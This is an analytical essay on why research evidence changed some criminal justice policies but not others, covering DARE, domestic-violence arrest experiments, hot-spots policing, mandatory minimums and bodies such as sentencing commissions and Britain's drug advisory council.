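Carol Weiss studied why schools had kept DARE. Her team visited 16 school districts in four states, and half the districts were using the programme. Few of the people they interviewed had read the studies, but almost all knew roughly what the researchers had found. Weiss had at first assumed that the schools hadn't heard about the research. Six districts had dropped DARE in the previous few years, and the negative findings had contributed to each decision. In one small town, a health coordinator acted after reading a critical magazine article that her husband had saved for her.

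Officials who kept DARE had reasons too. One school board member thought it silly to expect a few lessons to reduce drug use by themselves. Others valued the friendly relations the programme created between police, pupils and schools, or believed their own version was better than average. Weiss called this a mixture of "rationality and rationalization". Dennis Rosenbaum, who led the six-year study, was impatient with such reasoning because DARE had promoted itself only as a way to prevent drug use. He was right about how DARE had promoted itself, but a town may reasonably keep a programme for its other benefits.

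### Tonry's later verdict

Tonry was gloomier when he returned to the subject three years later. In *Evidence, Ideology, and Politics in the Making of American Criminal Justice Policy*, Tonry (2013) says that American criminology had grown since the 1970s, but evidence-based policy had not become the general rule. Better knowledge had influenced policy on only a few subjects, and the two best examples were policing and early childhood programmes.

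In policing, researchers repeatedly showed which methods did and didn't work, and the police repeatedly changed what they did. Programmes for young children, which aim to prevent later offending, developed more like a medicine. Researchers tested hypotheses and ran repeated pilots with strong evaluations, and governments widely adopted the improved versions. But on sentencing, guns and drugs, officials consistently ignored strong evidence.

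Tonry called the rehabilitation of offenders a hybrid. Research in the 1980s and 1990s overturned the belief that nothing works by showing that many programmes could improve offenders' lives and reduce reoffending. Officials took up the findings on reoffending but paid much less attention to offenders' welfare. A government can therefore use a body of research selectively without ignoring it.

The essay opens *Crime and Justice in America 1975-2025* (2013), a volume Tonry edited. Most of the other essays appear under two headings, "Evidence Seldom Matters" and "Evidence Often Matters", and there is no heading for cases in between.

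### Can anyone classify a subject in advance?

Tonry's classes would be most useful if we could classify a subject correctly before seeing what officials do, but his own examples suggest that this is difficult. Electronic monitoring appears in all three classes. He lists it among the subjects that raise ideological issues, uses improved electronic tags as an example of quick technical adoption, and uses tagging itself to show how Germany differed from England and the United States.

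This isn't necessarily a contradiction. Whether the state should track people at home is a moral question. A country faces technical questions, such as which tag has the better battery, only after it has answered that one. "Electronic monitoring" is too broad a label, so we have to classify the particular decision in a particular country.

DARE is harder to explain this way. Nearly everyone wanted children to avoid drugs, and whether the lessons helped was a factual question, so drug education looked like a technical subject. Neighborhood Watch is also hard to explain. Tonry says it kept spreading in the United States and England although evaluators could not show for many years that it affected crime. If we call these programmes ideological only because they survived bad results, no case could disprove the theory.

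The rest of the field has a similar weakness. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use* says social scientists have been better at describing how policy makers use research than at predicting it.

We can improve on Tonry's labels by asking what officials want before the evidence arrives. German officials wanted alternatives to short prison sentences, while officials at the American day-fine sites did not. We can also ask who would pay for the change, which would have shown that immobilisers were likely to cause trouble, and whether the existing policy has benefits that the researchers didn't measure. Weiss's interviewers found such benefits by asking local officials after most of the decisions had been made, but somebody could have asked them earlier.

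Windows of opportunity have the same problem, because it's easy to find a dramatic event before almost any reform. A fair test would specify what kind of event should open a window, and would also count the scandals and deaths that didn't lead to reform.

### Disagreement and neglect

Tonry has a low opinion of academics who complain that officials ignore them. He observes that they usually complain about capital punishment, mandatory penalties and long prison sentences, and he thinks their real grievance is that they dislike these policies. They are entitled to say so, like anyone else, but their expertise gives their moral views no special weight.

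Someone who believes that murderers deserve to die can accept every study of deterrence and still support executions. That person isn't neglecting the evidence, because the belief doesn't depend on whether executions deter murder.

Tonry doesn't always follow his own advice. He writes that in a rational world the United States would long ago have changed its policies on executions, mandatory sentences and drugs, but that is true only if the policies are meant to reduce crime and drug use. He gives a better reason for studying these policies elsewhere in the essay. Once researchers have shown that a punishment doesn't deter, its supporters have to defend it openly on moral grounds, which he thinks makes the debate more honest.

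The complaint that governments neglect evidence is also sometimes fair. California's governor Pete Wilson vetoed a bill to study the state's three strikes law, saying the law's benefits were obvious. In Britain, Blair's government was unwilling to evaluate whether its antisocial behaviour orders prevented anything. Both governments were making factual claims about crime but avoided testing them.

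### What to expect in other fields

Tonry's account isn't specific to crime, and much of the literature he relies on concerns education and health. If he is right, officials in any field should be quickest to act on evidence of a better way to do something they already want to do. The car cases suggest that the change should also be cheap for whoever has to make it. Evidence should seldom sway officials whose position depends on a moral belief or a public commitment, and some of them will try to block evaluations. The same findings should also lead to different policies in different countries.

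For subjects in the middle, we should expect negative results to accumulate for long periods with little visible effect, then rapid change after a scandal, a death or a change of government. Rock would expect the same timing, but Tonry thinks evidence has more influence on what happens next. If a scandal damaged several programmes at once, Tonry would expect those with good evaluations to survive more often than the others, while Rock would expect survival to depend mainly on which programmes had powerful supporters.

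When front-line managers make the decision, ignorance, lack of money and habit should explain more of the failures to use evidence than ideology does. Better communication and training should therefore help these managers more than they would help a minister.

Tonry made one forecast, that evidence would probably turn policy against Neighborhood Watch and, in England, closed-circuit television eventually, as it had with boot camps. He gave no date, so the survival of either programme can't prove him wrong. Anyone who uses his account to make predictions in another field needs to set a time limit.

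## Why did research change policing more than sentencing?

American criminologists, Tonry among them, often say that their research mattered for policing but not for sentencing. This contrast is a useful test of Tonry's and Rock's arguments because both cases involve the same country and period, and sometimes even the same researchers.

Research did change policing more than sentencing, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Police forces adopted promising findings much more readily than they dropped practices that later research had undermined. Legislators who ignored research on long prison sentences willingly used research that supported tougher policies.

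### Arrest and domestic violence

Until the 1980s, American police seldom arrested anyone for a minor assault at home. Officers usually tried to calm the couple or told one of them to leave for a while. Clinical psychologists thought the police should mediate, while women's groups wanted them to treat the violence as a crime. Nobody knew which response best prevented another assault.

*The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* (Sherman and Berk, 1984) reported the first controlled test of arrest for any crime. The experiment covered only minor assaults where the suspect and victim were both present when the police arrived. Officers carried pads of report forms in three colours, which the researchers had put in random order. In each case, the colour of the top form determined whether officers arrested the suspect, sent the suspect away for eight hours, or gave advice, which could include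 mediation.

Officers turned in 314 cases between March 1981 and August 1982, and the researchers followed each one for six months. After statistical adjustments, police records showed repeat violence by 10% of the suspects in the arrest group, 19% in the advice group and 24% of those sent away. Arrest was clearly better than sending the suspect away, but the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish advice from either. In interviews with victims, repeat violence was also lowest after arrest, but it was highest after advice.

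The experiment had problems. Three officers supplied almost 28% of the cases. Officers arrested nearly every suspect randomly assigned to arrest, but they carried out the other two responses only about three-quarters of the time, often because they made an arrest instead. The researchers interviewed only 62% of the victims even once. They checked for bias and concluded that these problems didn't invalidate the result. They said that one experiment didn't justify arresting every suspect and that other cities should repeat it. They thought police should make an arrest in most cases in the meantime.

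### How the finding spread

Lawrence Sherman, who directed the project, worked hard to publicise it. He persuaded a local television station to film the experiment and gave the *New York Times* an exclusive story on the preliminary results in 1983. The final results came out on the Sunday of a holiday weekend in 1984, when they would face little competition from other news. More than 300 newspapers carried the story.

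In *The Impact of Research on Legal Policy* (1989), Sherman and Cohn then measured the effect of the publicity, which researchers rarely do. Interviewers telephoned police departments in cities of more than 100,000 people in 1984, 1985 and 1986. The table gives the results for the 117 departments with usable answers from all three years.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest is the preferred policy for minor domestic assaults | 10% | 30% | 43% |
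| Respondent had definitely heard of the experiment | 31% | 71% | 71% |
| Of those who recognised it, share saying it had influenced policy | 7% | 32% | 45% |

The last row covers only 84 departments in 1986, so about a third of the whole group reported an influence, which is still a lot for one study.

Sherman was measuring the influence of his own experiment, but he and Cohn were frank about the other possible causes. A task force set up by the US Attorney General had also recommended changes, and a television film, *The Burning Bed*, had drawn attention to domestic violence. A jury had ordered a Connecticut town to pay $2.6 million after its police failed to make arrests. (Fear of such cases can't have been the whole story, since 15% of departments had faced lawsuits over false arrests in domestic cases and only 5% over failing to arrest.)

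Departments that knew the result were more likely to change their policy. Between 1984 and 1985, 34% of those whose spokesperson correctly recalled it moved to an arrest policy, compared with 5% of those whose spokesperson did not. But a department that had already decided to adopt a tougher policy might have looked for a study to justify it. The survey also recorded only official policy, not what officers did when they reached the house.

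The experiment most likely sped up a change that activists, lawyers and politicians were already demanding. Tonry would call this an open window of opportunity. Rock would point out that police chiefs had several reasons to approve of the change besides the research.

Richard Lempert, a legal scholar, called the experiment arguably the best field test ever done of a criminal justice policy. But he thought Sherman should have waited for other cities to repeat it before publicising it so widely, because arrest might do more harm than good elsewhere. Minneapolis, for example, was unusual in keeping arrested suspects in jail for at least a night. Sherman and Cohn replied that publicity had made it easier to find cities willing to repeat the experiment. The number of willing departments in their survey rose from 12 to 26 in a year.

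### What happened when other places tried it

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, paid to repeat the experiment elsewhere. Researchers completed it in Omaha, Charlotte, Milwaukee, Colorado Springs and Dade County, Florida, with mixed results. *The Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence* (Maxwell, Garner and Fagan, 2001) describes an early synthesis of all six experiments. Arrest modestly reduced repeat offending in three of them, while arrested suspects reoffended more in the other three. Sherman and Harris (2015) say arrest consistently helped when suspects had jobs but doubled reoffending when they were unemployed.

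Maxwell and colleagues suspected that the results disagreed partly because the five later teams had selected cases and measured violence differently, so they pooled the data and applied the same definitions throughout. Their analysis covered 4,032 incidents in which men had assaulted female partners, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence*. By the victims' accounts, about 36% of suspects in the arrest group reoffended, compared with 48% of the others. Police records showed much smaller reductions of 4% to 10%, depending on the measure, and none was statistically significant. The pooled data showed no sign that arrest made violence more likely, and a suspect's age and criminal record mattered more than what the police did.

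So arrest may well help a little, but this finding is weaker and less certain than the one 300 newspapers had reported. Many legislatures had already acted on the earlier finding. Sherman and Harris say more than half of the states made arrest mandatory for minor domestic violence during the 1980s, although other counts are lower. Sherman and Berk had not recommended mandatory arrest. The new laws also prevented researchers from repeating the experiment in those states, because officers could no longer let a lottery decide whether to make an arrest.

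The five later experiments had more than ten times as many cases as the first but changed far less. According to Sherman and Harris, they had little impact on state laws or police policies. Legislators have occasionally returned to the question. In 2021 Washington's legislature ordered a review of the research, which became *Mandatory Arrest for Domestic Violence*, a report by WSIPP, the state's public policy research institute.

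Policing is a mixed success for evidence. Research transformed police policy in the two years to 1986, but police and legislators kept the new policy after the evidence for it had weakened.

### Hot spots

Research on police patrol has a better record of changing practice. Crime is heavily concentrated in a few small places, such as street corners or blocks of shops, and hot-spots policing sends officers to those places more often. Many criminologists used to doubt that extra patrol measurably affected crime.

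Sherman and Weisburd (1995), in *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"*, tested the idea in Minneapolis. They used a year of calls to the police to identify 110 hot spots and randomly chose 55 for extra patrols. The trial ran from December 1988 to November 1989, according to CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website that reviews crime programmes. Observers spent 7,542 hours monitoring the hot spots. Those chosen for extra patrols got about twice as much police presence as the others. Calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%, and observers saw half as much disorder.

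Many others have since tried hot-spots policing. A large systematic review found 65 studies, 27 of them randomised, and reported crime reductions in 62 of its 78 tests, but described the average effect as small. In *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, Braga and Weisburd (2020) thought the reviewers' usual measure of effect size was misleading for studies that compared places rather than people. Using a measure based on the relative change in crime counts, they found an average reduction of 16%. Most studies have found little sign that hot-spots policing just moves crime around the corner, as critics often suspect it does. *Crime, Place, Policy and Politics* (2024), which covers 17 systematic reviews of hot-spots policing and other place-based measures, reaches the same conclusion.

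The police took to the idea. In a 2008 survey by the Police Executive Research Forum, an association of police leaders, nine out of ten American agencies said they used hot-spots enforcement. But the National Policing Institute points out that some of them counted whole neighbourhoods or patrol beats as hot spots, while the research is about much smaller places. The 90% figure is therefore best read as the share of agencies that use the term. In *Assessing the Practice of Hot Spots Policing*, Koper (2014) also found that police used the label for larger areas as well as very small ones, though his sample was mainly large city departments. Nobody seems to have a good figure for how many of the country's thousands of agencies do what Sherman and Weisburd tested.

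Another survey from 2008, of more than 1,000 agencies, helps explain the difference between using the term and using the method. In *Evidence-Based Policing and the Stratified Integration of Crime Analysis in Police Agencies*, Smith, Santos and Santos looked at whether patrol officers made proper use of crime analysis, which shows where and when crimes are happening. They found no connection between this and patrol commanders' commitment to crime analysis or evidence-based methods. Commanders can be persuaded by the research without changing how their officers work, which fits Tonry's view that the problems in day-to-day practice are managerial.

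Central government promoted hot-spots policing in England and Wales. The Home Office's *Hot spot policing in England and Wales, year ending March 2023* (2025) reports that ministers announced funding in April 2021 for the 18 forces with the most serious violence, after two successful pilots. Two more forces joined that September. By 2024–25 all 43 forces received funding, according to slides by Wire (2026) of the College of Policing, the professional body for the police.

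The results were weaker than the trials had suggested. The programme seemed cost-effective at first, but the Home Office found a statistically significant fall in crime in only two or three of 19 force-level results. The likely reasons, it said, were that pilots tend to do better than national programmes, and that crime was lower than in the United States, where much of the research came from, so a reduction was harder to detect. For the year ending March 2023, it found no significant effect on crime, although more crimes in the hot spots ended in what it calls a positive outcome.

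The Home Office published that disappointing result in March 2025, near the end of the financial year in which all 43 forces received money. The funding decision came before the evaluation, as Rock would expect. It was still fairly reasonable, since ministers had dozens of other studies and one bad year doesn't outweigh them. The bigger problem may be how forces used the money. The N8 Policing Research Partnership's *Hotspot Policing* (2026) reports Wire's view that implementation has been uneven, with priorities and the types of crime covered changing from one fund to the next.

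### Three strikes and mandatory minimums

A mandatory minimum sentence law sets the shortest prison term a judge can impose for certain crimes. Three-strikes laws are among the harshest, and typically require at least 25 years for a third felony. Mandatory minimums were out of favour in 1970, when Congress repealed most of the federal ones. By 2013 every state and the federal government had them for drug offences, violent crimes or repeat offenders, according to Tonry's *Sentencing in America, 1975–2025* (2013).

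Tonry summarises decades of research showing that mandatory sentencing laws have little or no effect on crime rates. They shift power from judges to prosecutors, who can largely determine the sentence by choosing the charge. Judges and lawyers often think the required sentences are unjustly severe, so they find ways round them. By lengthening prison terms, the laws also became a major cause of the fivefold rise in the American imprisonment rate between 1972 and 2007.

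Tonry is a committed critic of the laws, and the research is slightly less one-sided than he suggests. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated in 2007 that California's law reduced felony arrests by 17% to 20% among offenders who already had two strikes, but they also thought it was a very expensive way to prevent crime. Supporters of the law could cite the first finding, but it wouldn't help them much against someone who wanted to spend the money on police instead.

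Legislatures mostly left the sentencing laws alone, and almost all were still in force in 2013. States passed few new laws of the harshest type after 1996. After 2000, many narrowed some penalties or allowed earlier release, generally to save money. Tonry describes most of these changes as nibbling at the edges. California's voters went further in 2012, limiting the 25-year sentence mainly to people whose third crime was serious or violent. Congress reduced some federal mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in the First Step Act of 2018.

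Tonry says research did have a significant influence on American sentencing between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Reformers wanted judges and parole boards to treat similar offenders alike, and researchers could show that some types of guidelines achieved this. Punishment was a moral subject then too, but the politics changed. Tonry argues that Republican politicians had found they could use crime to attract white voters who felt threatened by the civil rights movement, and that the effectiveness of a penalty stopped mattering once crime policy became a contest between right and wrong.

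Other countries that copied American mandatory sentencing laws usually weakened them. England's 1997 three-strikes law let judges impose a different sentence if they believed justice required it, according to Tonry's 2010 essay. Canada, Australia and South Africa adopted mandatory minimums far shorter than the American ones.

### Short sentences in England and Wales

England and Wales have since provided a good test of whether evidence can make sentencing more lenient. In 2019 the Ministry of Justice compared similar offenders and found that the one-year reoffending rate was about 4 percentage points higher after prison sentences of under 12 months than after sentences served in the community. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the courts may have imprisoned people for reasons the data didn't capture, but it was a large official study and it agreed with earlier ones.

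David Gauke, the Conservative justice secretary at the time, argued for abolishing most sentences of six months or less. He left office that summer, and the next government dropped the idea. By late 2023 the prisons were almost full, and another Conservative justice secretary, Alex Chalk, introduced a bill that would have made courts suspend most sentences of 12 months or less, so that offenders would go to prison only if they broke the conditions. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

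The incoming Labour government had to release thousands of prisoners early to free up places. It asked Gauke to lead an Independent Sentencing Review, and told him to make sure prisons always had room for the most dangerous offenders. His May 2025 report recommended that courts use sentences of under a year only in exceptional circumstances. The Sentencing Act 2026 then created a presumption that courts will suspend sentences of 12 months or less, with some exceptions.

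The shortage of prison places explains the timing much better than the evidence does. The main study was available in 2019, when its most prominent supporter was running the department, and nothing happened. But the shortage alone doesn't explain why the government chose short sentences. People serving them make up a large share of those entering prison but fill only a small share of places at any one time, so a minister who cared only about space would have concentrated on longer sentences. The Act does also allow many people with longer sentences to leave earlier. The evidence gave ministers an argument they badly needed, that sending fewer people to prison would reduce crime.

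This is close to Tonry's account of boot camps. Rock can easily explain why ministers cited the research, but he has more trouble explaining the choice of short sentences in particular, unless he accepts that research did more than justify decisions.

### Which explanation works best?

An obvious difference is that sentencing has more approvers, in Rock's terms. A police chief can send more patrols to a street corner next week without asking a legislature. Changing an American sentencing law usually requires the approval of both legislative houses and the governor, and the politicians involved may all worry about the next election. This explains why policing is easier to change, but not which findings are adopted. State legislatures quickly passed mandatory arrest laws after the Minneapolis experiment, and police departments taught DARE for years despite unfavorable evaluations.

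Policing research also gets faster results. Sherman and Weisburd needed a year of extra patrols, and the domestic violence researchers needed six months of follow-up. If a law adds ten years to a prison sentence, researchers can't measure how the extra years affect that person's later behaviour until well after the legislators who voted for it have left office. Researchers also can't assign 25-year sentences at random, so they rely on statistical comparisons that are easier to dispute. Slow results might excuse the legislators of the early 1990s, but they don't explain why the laws stayed in force through another twenty years of research.

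Tonry would stress that punishment raises moral questions, while deciding where to station patrol cars doesn't. He is surely right about hot spots, but his argument fits domestic violence less well. Few subjects raised stronger feelings in the 1980s, yet a study changed policy remarkably fast. Strong moral feeling seems to make officials more receptive to evidence for one side of an argument and less receptive to evidence for the other.

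Sentencing research gives more examples of this. Sherman and Cohn mention Robert Martinson's work in the 1970s on the failure of rehabilitation programmes. Opponents of those programmes cited it widely, although other researchers thought he had concluded too much from too little evidence. Sherman and Cohn also mention Peter Greenwood's scale for predicting which offenders would commit the most crime, so that judges could imprison them for longer. It was apparently influential, even though critics found that it was wrong too often. Policy makers in the tough-on-crime years used the parts of criminology that supported what they wanted to do.

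In *The Role of Research and Researchers in Crime and Justice Policy*, Mears (2010) recalls asking a state legislator whether it would matter if a large body of research showed that cheaper alternatives worked just as well as supermax prisons, which hold prisoners in extreme isolation at great expense. The legislator said it would not, because the lawmakers had decided that they wanted a supermax prison. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates the problem with three-strikes laws fairly well.

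Hot-spots research suited the police in a way that research on long sentences could never suit the legislators who supported them. It found that patrol, which police already did and the public liked, could reduce crime if it was better aimed. Police could act on this finding without admitting a mistake or giving up officers. We should therefore be careful about treating hot-spots policing as a case of research overcoming resistance, since no powerful group of police leaders opposed patrol.

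The usual comparison is also unfair, because it sets mostly new practices that the police adopted against old laws that legislators failed to repeal. In both fields, ending a policy is harder than adopting one. An existing policy has staff, a budget and people who publicly defend it, and whoever ends it takes the blame if a crime follows. The police kept their arrest policies after the replications, just as legislators kept their mandatory minimums.

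In these cases, the best predictor of whether research changed policy is whether the finding supported something the people in charge already had reason to want. The number of people who had to agree comes second, and it mainly affected how fast policy changed. Moral feeling matters because it shapes what officials want. This supports Rock's account of why policies pass or fail, but Tonry is right that evidence can still affect the choice between options, as it probably did with short sentences. As with Rock's list, anyone who uses this explanation to make predictions has to establish, before the study comes out, what officials want.

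### How well do we know any of this?

In 2010, when criminologists were arguing about how to increase their influence on policy, Daniel Mears said he knew of no study that documented in a "rigorous, generalizable manner" how research affects public opinion, laws, court decisions and programmes. He imagined 100 criminologists who wanted to change the world and another 100 who only wanted to understand crime. He didn't think anyone could say which group would have more influence on policy.

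Most of the evidence is still case histories, which people tend to write about dramatic successes and infuriating failures. Sherman and Cohn came closer than most to a real measurement because they asked the same departments the same questions over several years. But they studied one unusually famous experiment, and began only after its first results had appeared in the press. Later surveys of hot-spots policing recorded whether police said they used it, which doesn't establish that research was the reason. No study yet seems to meet Mears's standard for crime policy as a whole.

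Researchers could do such a study by drawing a random sample of new findings, writing down what each one implied and who would have to agree, and following all of them for ten years. The sample would include the many findings that nobody hears about again, which are missing from almost every account of research and policy.

A similar series of replications would need a patient funder, and the United States is now less likely to provide one. In April 2025 the Justice Department cancelled more than 350 grants for public safety work, some of which paid for research. The department's research institute had spent about $750,000 on each of the five domestic violence replications. Without that money, American police and legislators would have had only the Minneapolis result to rely on.

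## Did expert bodies with legal duties fare better in criminal justice?

Governments now employ technical staff to test AI models, and some have set procedures for receiving the results. University criminologists seldom had an official role or a set way to submit their findings, so their failures may be a poor guide to AI. Criminal justice has also had official expert bodies, some with considerable legal powers, and their record is a fairer comparison.

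The laws governing such bodies create four kinds of duty: to publish findings, to consult others before acting, to give reasons for a decision, and to base the decision on the evidence. The last is the most demanding. It also matters who owes the duty, because a requirement that advisers publish a report places no duty on the minister who receives it.

### Prison beds in Minnesota

In 1978 Minnesota's legislature created a commission to write sentencing guidelines for the state's judges. Its nine members included judges, a prosecutor, a public defender and the head of the prison system. The law required them to take current practice and prison capacity into "substantial consideration".

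The Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission decided that its guidelines should not fill the prisons beyond the 2,072 beds the state already had, according to its *Report to the Legislature* (1980). It could have met its legal duty just by discussing capacity. Staff studied 2,339 convicted felons and 847 people leaving prison to find out what judges and the parole board were doing. With a $7,500 grant, they also developed a computer model that estimated how many prisoners each version of the guidelines would produce.

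The guidelines were a grid, with the seriousness of the crime on one side and the offender's record on the other. A line across the grid separated the cases that should normally lead to prison from those that should not. The model ruled out some positions for the line. For example, the state didn't have enough prison beds for a line that based imprisonment very heavily on the seriousness of the current crime. The commission chose among the remaining options on principle, and aimed to keep the average prison population 5% below capacity.

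The guidelines took effect on 1 May 1980 without needing a vote by the legislature, though it could have decided otherwise. Judges could depart from them but had to give written reasons, and either side could appeal. Tonry (2010) says guidelines of this type reduced sentencing disparities and made prison needs predictable, and that a dozen or more states followed the examples of Minnesota and Washington.

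However, the duty to consider capacity applied only to the commission, and legislators repeatedly lengthened sentences. A 2001 law that made repeat drink-driving a felony required 683 prison beds, and tougher penalties passed in 2006 and 2007 required another 411, MinnPost (2015) reported from the commission's data. By then the prisons were over capacity, even though changes in the law had already forced the state to add nearly 3,000 beds, according to MPR News' *Few gun offenders draw minimum sentences* (2015). The current law, Minnesota Statutes' *Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission* (2025), makes public safety the commission's "primary consideration" and prison capacity one of several other things it must consider.

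Congress gave the US Sentencing Commission a stronger instruction in *28 USC 994*, which requires sentencing guidelines to "minimize the likelihood" that the federal prison population will exceed capacity. Federal prisons were at 159% of capacity in 1987, when the Bureau of Prisons was responsible for about 50,000 people. By 1994 it had more than 92,000, an increase that the U.S. Sentencing Commission (1994) attributes to the sentencing reform and mandatory minimum laws of the mid-1980s. A federal appeals court later rejected a defendant's argument that a sentence broke the capacity rule, according to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Williams* (1999).

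So the weaker wording had more effect. Minnesota's commissioners chose to treat capacity as a limit. The federal commissioners had to work with the mandatory minimums that Congress had just passed, and the court's decision suggests that prisoners couldn't use the capacity rule to get their sentences reduced.

### Crack and powder cocaine

The US Sentencing Commission also spent 15 years trying to change the penalties for crack, a smokable drug made from powder cocaine. In 1986 Congress set the same five-year minimum sentence for trafficking 5 grams of crack as for 500 grams of powder, a ratio of 100 to 1. Congress acted soon after the death of Len Bias, a young basketball star. Early reports wrongly blamed crack for his death, according to the Commission's *Report to the Congress* (2015).

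Congress asked the commission in 1994 to study the subject, and in February 1995 the commission strongly recommended against the ratio. The commissioners all agreed that their guidelines should abandon it, but they voted only 4–3 to treat the two drugs equally. (They couldn't change the statutory minimums, which only Congress could do.)

Amendments to the guidelines take effect unless Congress modifies or rejects them within 180 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review of Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2023), a senator introduced a bill to reject the crack amendment on 18 September 1995, and President Clinton signed the bill six weeks later, on 30 October.

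Clinton didn't dispute that the ratio was too high, and conceded in his *Statement on Signing Legislation Rejecting U.S. Sentencing Commission Recommendations* (1995) that "some adjustment is warranted". But he thought the violence around crack justified tough penalties, and he refused to let dealers believe that "the cost of doing business is going down". The new law required the commission to study the question again.

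The Sentencing Commission produced further reports in 1997, 2002 and 2007. In 2002 it recommended a ratio of no more than 20 to 1. It found that the penalties exaggerated how harmful crack was compared with powder, applied most often to low-level offenders and fell mostly on minorities. In 2007 it also modestly cut its own guideline penalties for crack, and Congress let the change stand. The Supreme Court then confirmed that judges could use a different ratio when applying the guidelines, which were by then advisory.

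Congress finally passed the Fair Sentencing Act in 2010. It reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 and abolished the minimum sentence for simple possession of crack. The number of crack offenders sentenced in federal courts fell from 4,730 in 2010 to 2,366 in 2014, although the decline had started before the Act. Crack use continued to fall.

The evidence can't explain why the change came in 2010, because the main objections to the ratio had been in print since 1995. It probably did influence the size of the change, since senators reached 18 to 1 by bargaining but ended up close to the commission's figure. Equal treatment still isn't law. A bill to provide it passed the House of Representatives by 361 votes to 66 in 2021 but then stalled in the Senate, according to Princeton University's public policy school (Princeton SPIA, 2024).

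The commission's overall record looks much better than this. According to *Amending the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (Sidhu and Wilhelm, 2025), it proposed more than 800 amendments between 1987 and 2024, and Congress rejected only two. The other rejected amendment concerned money laundering. But many amendments were technical or carried out instructions from Congress. Commissioners can also avoid rejection by proposing only what Congress would accept, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that consulting Congress in advance would help them judge this. Congress can also stop the commission's work without rejecting anything. From 2019 to 2022, the commission couldn't propose amendments because it had too few Senate-confirmed members.

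### The drug advisers

Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs has much less power. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 puts illegal drugs into classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for class A. Ministers must consult the council before changing a drug's class, but they don't have to follow its advice.

In 2004 ministers moved cannabis from class B to class C, as the council had recommended. They later asked the council to review the classification, partly because of concern about stronger cannabis and mental illness. Most members still favoured class C, but the Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, returned the drug to class B in January 2009. Soon afterwards she also rejected the council's advice to move ecstasy from class A to class B.

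David Nutt, a specialist in how drugs affect the brain, was the council's chair by then. In October 2009 he published a lecture that ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and criticised the decision on cannabis. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, saying he couldn't both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Several other members resigned.

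Ministers consulted the council as the Act requires and then rejected its advice, which the Act allows. The decision was also defensible, since a minister may want a drug's class to express disapproval or to allow for uncertain risks. The council can estimate how harmful a drug is, but it has no special authority on how cautious the law should be. Dismissing Nutt is harder to defend, because it gave other advisers a reason to keep quiet about evidence that would embarrass a minister.

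In 2010 the government adopted principles under which ministers should explain publicly why they have rejected scientific advice. Ministers still went against the council's advice when they banned khat, a mild plant stimulant, in 2014 and tightened the law on nitrous oxide in 2023. They were much more receptive when the council wanted a ban. In 2010 they outlawed the stimulant mephedrone within about three weeks of the council recommending it. These are only a few cases, but they resemble the pattern in research on sentence severity, where policymakers more readily accepted evidence for tougher policies.

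### An institute that legislators chose to use

The state legislature created the Washington State Institute for Public Policy in 1983 to carry out studies that legislators request. Legislators sit on its board, but the institute has no power to give orders.

In 2005 the state expected to need two new prisons by 2020 and possibly another by 2030. The legislature asked the institute whether any programmes could reduce the need for them. Researchers reviewed 571 evaluations of programmes in prisons, in the community and for children, and estimated how much each type reduced crime. They compared the cost of each programme with the savings to taxpayers and victims. For example, a programme that costs $2,000 per person and prevents one crime for every ten participants breaks even if the average crime costs taxpayers and victims $20,000.

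In 2007 the legislature put about $48 million into programmes that did well in the analysis, and the state reduced its plans for new prison places. This is one of the clearest examples of research affecting a criminal justice budget. The legislators had asked for the analysis themselves, and they faced large costs if they did nothing.

The institute also checked what happened when the state paid for programmes that had worked elsewhere. In its evaluation of a family therapy for young offenders, felony reoffending was 38% lower when the therapists were competent, but no lower when they were not. Legislators who funded the programme without making sure the therapists were competent might have wasted their money.

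Its influence on spending didn't extend equally to punishment. Washington's voters passed a three-strikes law in 1993, and the state still has one.

### What went wrong with the Crime Reduction Programme

In April 1999, the Home Office launched the Crime Reduction Programme to fund projects that research supported, evaluate them, and expand the ones that worked. The programme had staff, money and political support, but no law required anyone to act on the findings.

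Tonry describes a £400 million, ten-year programme that was abandoned within three years, but the £400 million was for the first three years only. The evaluations he cites, by Mike Maguire and by Sandra Nutley and Peter Homel, describe a programme that its designers hoped would last ten years. Its three-year budget was £250 million at the start, plus roughly £150 million more for closed-circuit television, and the programme ended in 2002 when that period was over. Tonry is right that it fell far short of its ambitions, but the government didn't back out of a £400 million commitment with most of the money still to come.

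The evaluations do support Tonry's complaints about political interference and poor management. Ministers wanted projects to start quickly and reduce crime within three years, while researchers needed time to find out what worked. Many local partnerships couldn't recruit enough staff. Projects began late or changed along the way, so evaluators sometimes had little to evaluate. There was also little evidence to support the extra spending on cameras.

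The programme's biggest problem was that it produced fewer clear results than its designers had promised, and a legal duty to use the results wouldn't have solved that.

### The Sentencing Council dispute

The Sentencing Council for England and Wales used to be more independent than the drug advisers. The law required it to consult the Lord Chancellor and the House of Commons Justice Committee on its guidelines, but it didn't need their consent. Eight of its 14 members came from the judiciary, and the others included a chief police officer and the Director of Public Prosecutions.

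On 5 March 2025 the council published a guideline on when courts should ask for a pre-sentence report, in which a probation officer describes the offender's circumstances and the risk the offender poses. Under the guideline, a report would normally be necessary for offenders in any of several groups, including pregnant women, sole carers of young children, and people from ethnic, cultural or faith minorities.

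Lord Justice William Davis, the council's chair, explained in *Imposition Guideline* (2025) that minorities were on the list because people from certain ethnic minorities were more likely than white offenders to receive an immediate prison sentence for some types of offence. Nobody knew why, but the council thought that giving courts more information might help.

It had followed the procedure carefully. Members discussed the guideline at 15 meetings, and the Lord Chancellor's representative never expressed concern about the wording. Of the 150 consultation responses, only eight objected to including minorities. The Conservative minister then responsible welcomed the fuller guidance. Ministry officials went through the final text two days before publication and didn't object either.

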